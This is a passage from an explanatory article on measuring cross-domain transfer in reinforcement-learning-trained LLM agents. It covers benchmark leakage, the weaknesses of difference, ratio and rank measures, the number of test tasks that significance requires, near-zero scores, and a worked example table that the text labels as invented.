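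The remedy is to make these decisions in advance or base them on other data. Mehta and colleagues decided to use the final version of their coding agent before testing it, and tuned no settings on the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues averaged a fixed set of late versions. A team that needs external feedback during development can get it from one unfamiliar domain and save others for the final test.

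Researchers should disclose even small uses of external test scores during development. In the office study, Toolathlon scores influenced only the initial choice of model and teacher. No external score affected the reward, the training settings, the choice of trained version or when training stopped.

Researchers can also bias the results by testing many domains and publishing only the favourable results. According to the coding study, its six benchmarks were the only ones evaluated. Scores on different parts of a benchmark can also move in different directions. On BFCL, the office agent gained about 5 points on the agentic and multi-turn parts but fell slightly on two others. A full report gives results for every domain tested and for each distinct part of a benchmark.

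### What different measures show

The simplest summary is the average change on in-domain tests and the average change on cross-domain tests. Xi and colleagues call these the held-in and held-out changes, and also report an overall change across all five environments. Other summaries use the difference or ratio of the two averages. The table shows these measures for the five 7B agents whose scores appeared earlier.

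| Training environment | In-domain change | Cross-domain change | Difference | Cross-domain ÷ in-domain | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | 53.2 | 8% | +15.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | **9.0** | **40%** | +7.7 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | **+6.7** | 40.6 | 14% | +14.8 |
| ALFWorld | **+65.4** | +3.1 | 62.3 | 5% | **+15.6** |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | 25.0 | −15% | +1.8 |

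(Bold marks the best value in each column, taking a smaller difference as better.)

Which agent looks best depends on the measure. Training on TextCraft helped most in other environments. Training on ALFWorld produced the largest overall change because of its large in-domain gain, but it helped less in other environments than training on three of the other four did. Training on BabyAI lowered the average score in other environments, but its overall change was still positive.

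The difference between the two changes is a poor measure of harm. BabyAI has the second-smallest difference, yet it is the only environment here whose agent got worse elsewhere on average. WebShop's difference is twice as large because its agent learned more in WebShop, and that agent's average score in the other environments rose. Evidence of forgetting has to come from a fall in cross-domain scores, because the gap between in-domain and cross-domain scores can grow without one.

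The ratio measures how much of the in-domain gain carried over to other domains, but it favours agents that learned little in-domain. SearchQA's ratio is almost three times TextCraft's, although training on TextCraft improved results in other domains slightly more. When the in-domain gain is close to zero, the ratio is almost meaningless. For example, an agent that gained one point on each kind of test would have a ratio of 100%.

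Relative change divides the gain by the starting score, so it is unstable when that score is near zero. Surge AI's coding agent improved from 1 of 74 tasks to 8 of 66 on Terminal-Bench 3, a relative gain of about 800%. If the original model had solved just one more task, the gain would have been about 350%. On Terminal-Bench 4, the original model solved no tasks, so the relative gain is undefined. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved 35 more tasks than before, but the relative gain is only 8%.

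Rank sums, such as Liu and colleagues' ranking score, avoid these problems but discard the size and direction of each change. The agent trained in ScienceWorld ranked first in every test even though its performance fell in every one. Ranks can help someone choose between training environments, but they cannot show whether training in any of them improved on the initial policy.

Even the cross-domain average can hide a large loss. SearchQA's average of +5.9 points includes a gain of 18.5 in WebShop and a loss of 9.8 in ALFWorld. For someone who wants an agent for household tasks, the ALFWorld result is more useful than the average. A good report gives the starting and final scores for every domain, so readers can calculate any of the other measures.

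### How many tasks a test needs

The number of test tasks limits how small a change researchers can detect. The best comparison is paired, with the initial policy and the trained agent attempting the same tasks. Only tasks whose outcome changes help to tell the two apart. If training had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change from failure to success or from success to failure. The chance that all of $m$ changed tasks would go the same way is

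$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

The p-value is 6.3% for five changed tasks and 3.1% for six, so a result needs at least six changed tasks to pass the usual 5% threshold, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out. With 60 test tasks, six changed tasks are a 10-point change. A method that truly improved 5% of those tasks would pass the threshold only about 8% of the time, and researchers would need 157 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

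The next table extends the calculation to other test sizes, with one attempt per task. The first results column gives the smallest gain that could pass the threshold. The second and third give the true gain needed to pass it 80% of the time. The second assumes that no task gets worse, and the third that 5% of tasks go from success to failure. All gains are net changes in percentage points.

| Test tasks | Smallest significant gain | Reliably detectable, no losses | Reliably detectable, 5% losses |
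|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5 |

The last column is usually the most realistic, because some outcomes change by chance. Le and colleagues found that two identical evaluations of the same model disagreed on about 6% of tasks. In the experiments with small agents, average cross-domain changes ranged from about 3 to 10 points. A test with 100 tasks and one attempt at each would miss most changes of that size but would easily detect in-domain gains of 40 or 50 points. Using equal test sizes can therefore make training look effective in-domain and neutral in other domains when it has caused a moderate loss there.

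A paired comparison can detect much smaller differences between models than an unpaired one. With the 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, the smallest detectable difference for a typical pair of models is 9.2 points in a paired comparison and 18.3 in an unpaired one. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

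Readers can make a paired comparison only if researchers publish each task's outcome. The office agent's in-domain score rose from 4 to 11 of 40 tasks. It could have gained seven tasks and lost none, or gained nine and lost two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time in the first case and 6.5% of the time in the second.

Repeating each task reduces the noise from individual attempts but doesn't make the set of tasks more varied. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), models attempted 36 tasks 13 times under each condition, giving 468 pairs of results. Because results on the same task were similar, these pairs provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome measured. The paper concludes that adding tasks rather than repetitions would have made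 the test more sensitive.

Different tasks can also be related. *OpenGameEval* has 84 tasks but only 11 game worlds, so it recalculated the uncertainty with worlds instead of tasks as the units. The same reasoning applies to cross-domain tests. A thousand tasks in ALFWorld can measure transfer to ALFWorld precisely, but they count as only one environment in a claim about unfamiliar environments in general. By the calculation above, it would take six independent environments, all with scores changing in the same direction, for that pattern alone to pass the 5% threshold.

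### Null results and scores near zero

A change that doesn't reach the threshold doesn't show that training had no effect. To argue that an agent has not got worse, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Suppose 10% of task outcomes change after training, half in each direction, so the measured change is zero. The 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way with 40 tasks, 6 with 100 and 2.8 with 500, so only the 500-task test could rule out a 3-point loss.

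Even a narrow confidence interval can be misleading when success rates are close to zero. In the students' ALFWorld test of BabyAI's action list, for example, the untrained model succeeded so rarely that training could hardly have lowered its score.

A test made up of long tasks can miss large improvements in an agent's skill. If a task requires 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes about 0.08% of such tasks. Raising its accuracy to 80% per step increases that to 1.2%, which is still less than one success on average in a test of 80 tasks. Another 10-point gain, to 90% per step, has a much larger effect on the score, raising it to 12%.

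Liu and colleagues dealt with near-zero scores by training the initial policy further, but this changed the model whose transfer they measured. Researchers who want to keep the original model can add easier tasks or give credit for partial progress. Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 92% of the τ²-Bench telecom tasks before Chen and colleagues trained it, so no method could have gained more than 8 percentage points there.

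### Reading a results table

The table below shows what a full report might look like for an invented agent. Its developers fine-tuned a model on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulated shop, using three random seeds. Each test has 500 tasks. Scores are percentages, and the intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of seeds.

| Test | What differs from training | Original model | After SFT | After RL, by seed | Average change from RL (95% interval) |
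|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shopping requests | Requests only | 20 | 35 | 68, 70, 72 | +35 (+30 to +40) |
| Same requests, new harness | Harness | 18 | 27 | 41, 45, 49 | +18 (+14 to +22) |
| Household tasks | Tools, states, goals | 40 | 45 | 39, 41, 43 | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| Customer service | States, goals, some tools | 30 | 38 | 37, 46, 49 | +6 (+2 to +10) |
| Laboratory tasks | Tools, states, goals | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 (−1 to +1) |

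The first row shows the in-domain gain. About half of it remains in the new harness, so the agent learned something about shopping that doesn't depend on its usual interface. The individual results in the last three rows show that training affected other work more than their average change of +0.7 suggests.

In the household test, the three final agents score one point higher than the original model on average, but all of them score below the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning raised the score, and reinforcement learning then removed most of the gain. Without the SFT column, this would look like a small positive transfer.

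The interval for the customer-service gain excludes zero, but one of the three training runs scored below the fine-tuned model, so another run might also bring no improvement. Some tools also appear in both training and test. Before claiming that training on shopping tasks improves customer service, the developers could train with more seeds and separately score the test tasks that don't use the shared tools.

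The laboratory row has the narrowest interval but is the least informative. The fine-tuned model solved only 2% of the laboratory tasks, so losing the skill completely would barely lower the score. To measure how shopping practice affects laboratory work, the developers would need laboratory tasks that the model sometimes solves before the practice begins.
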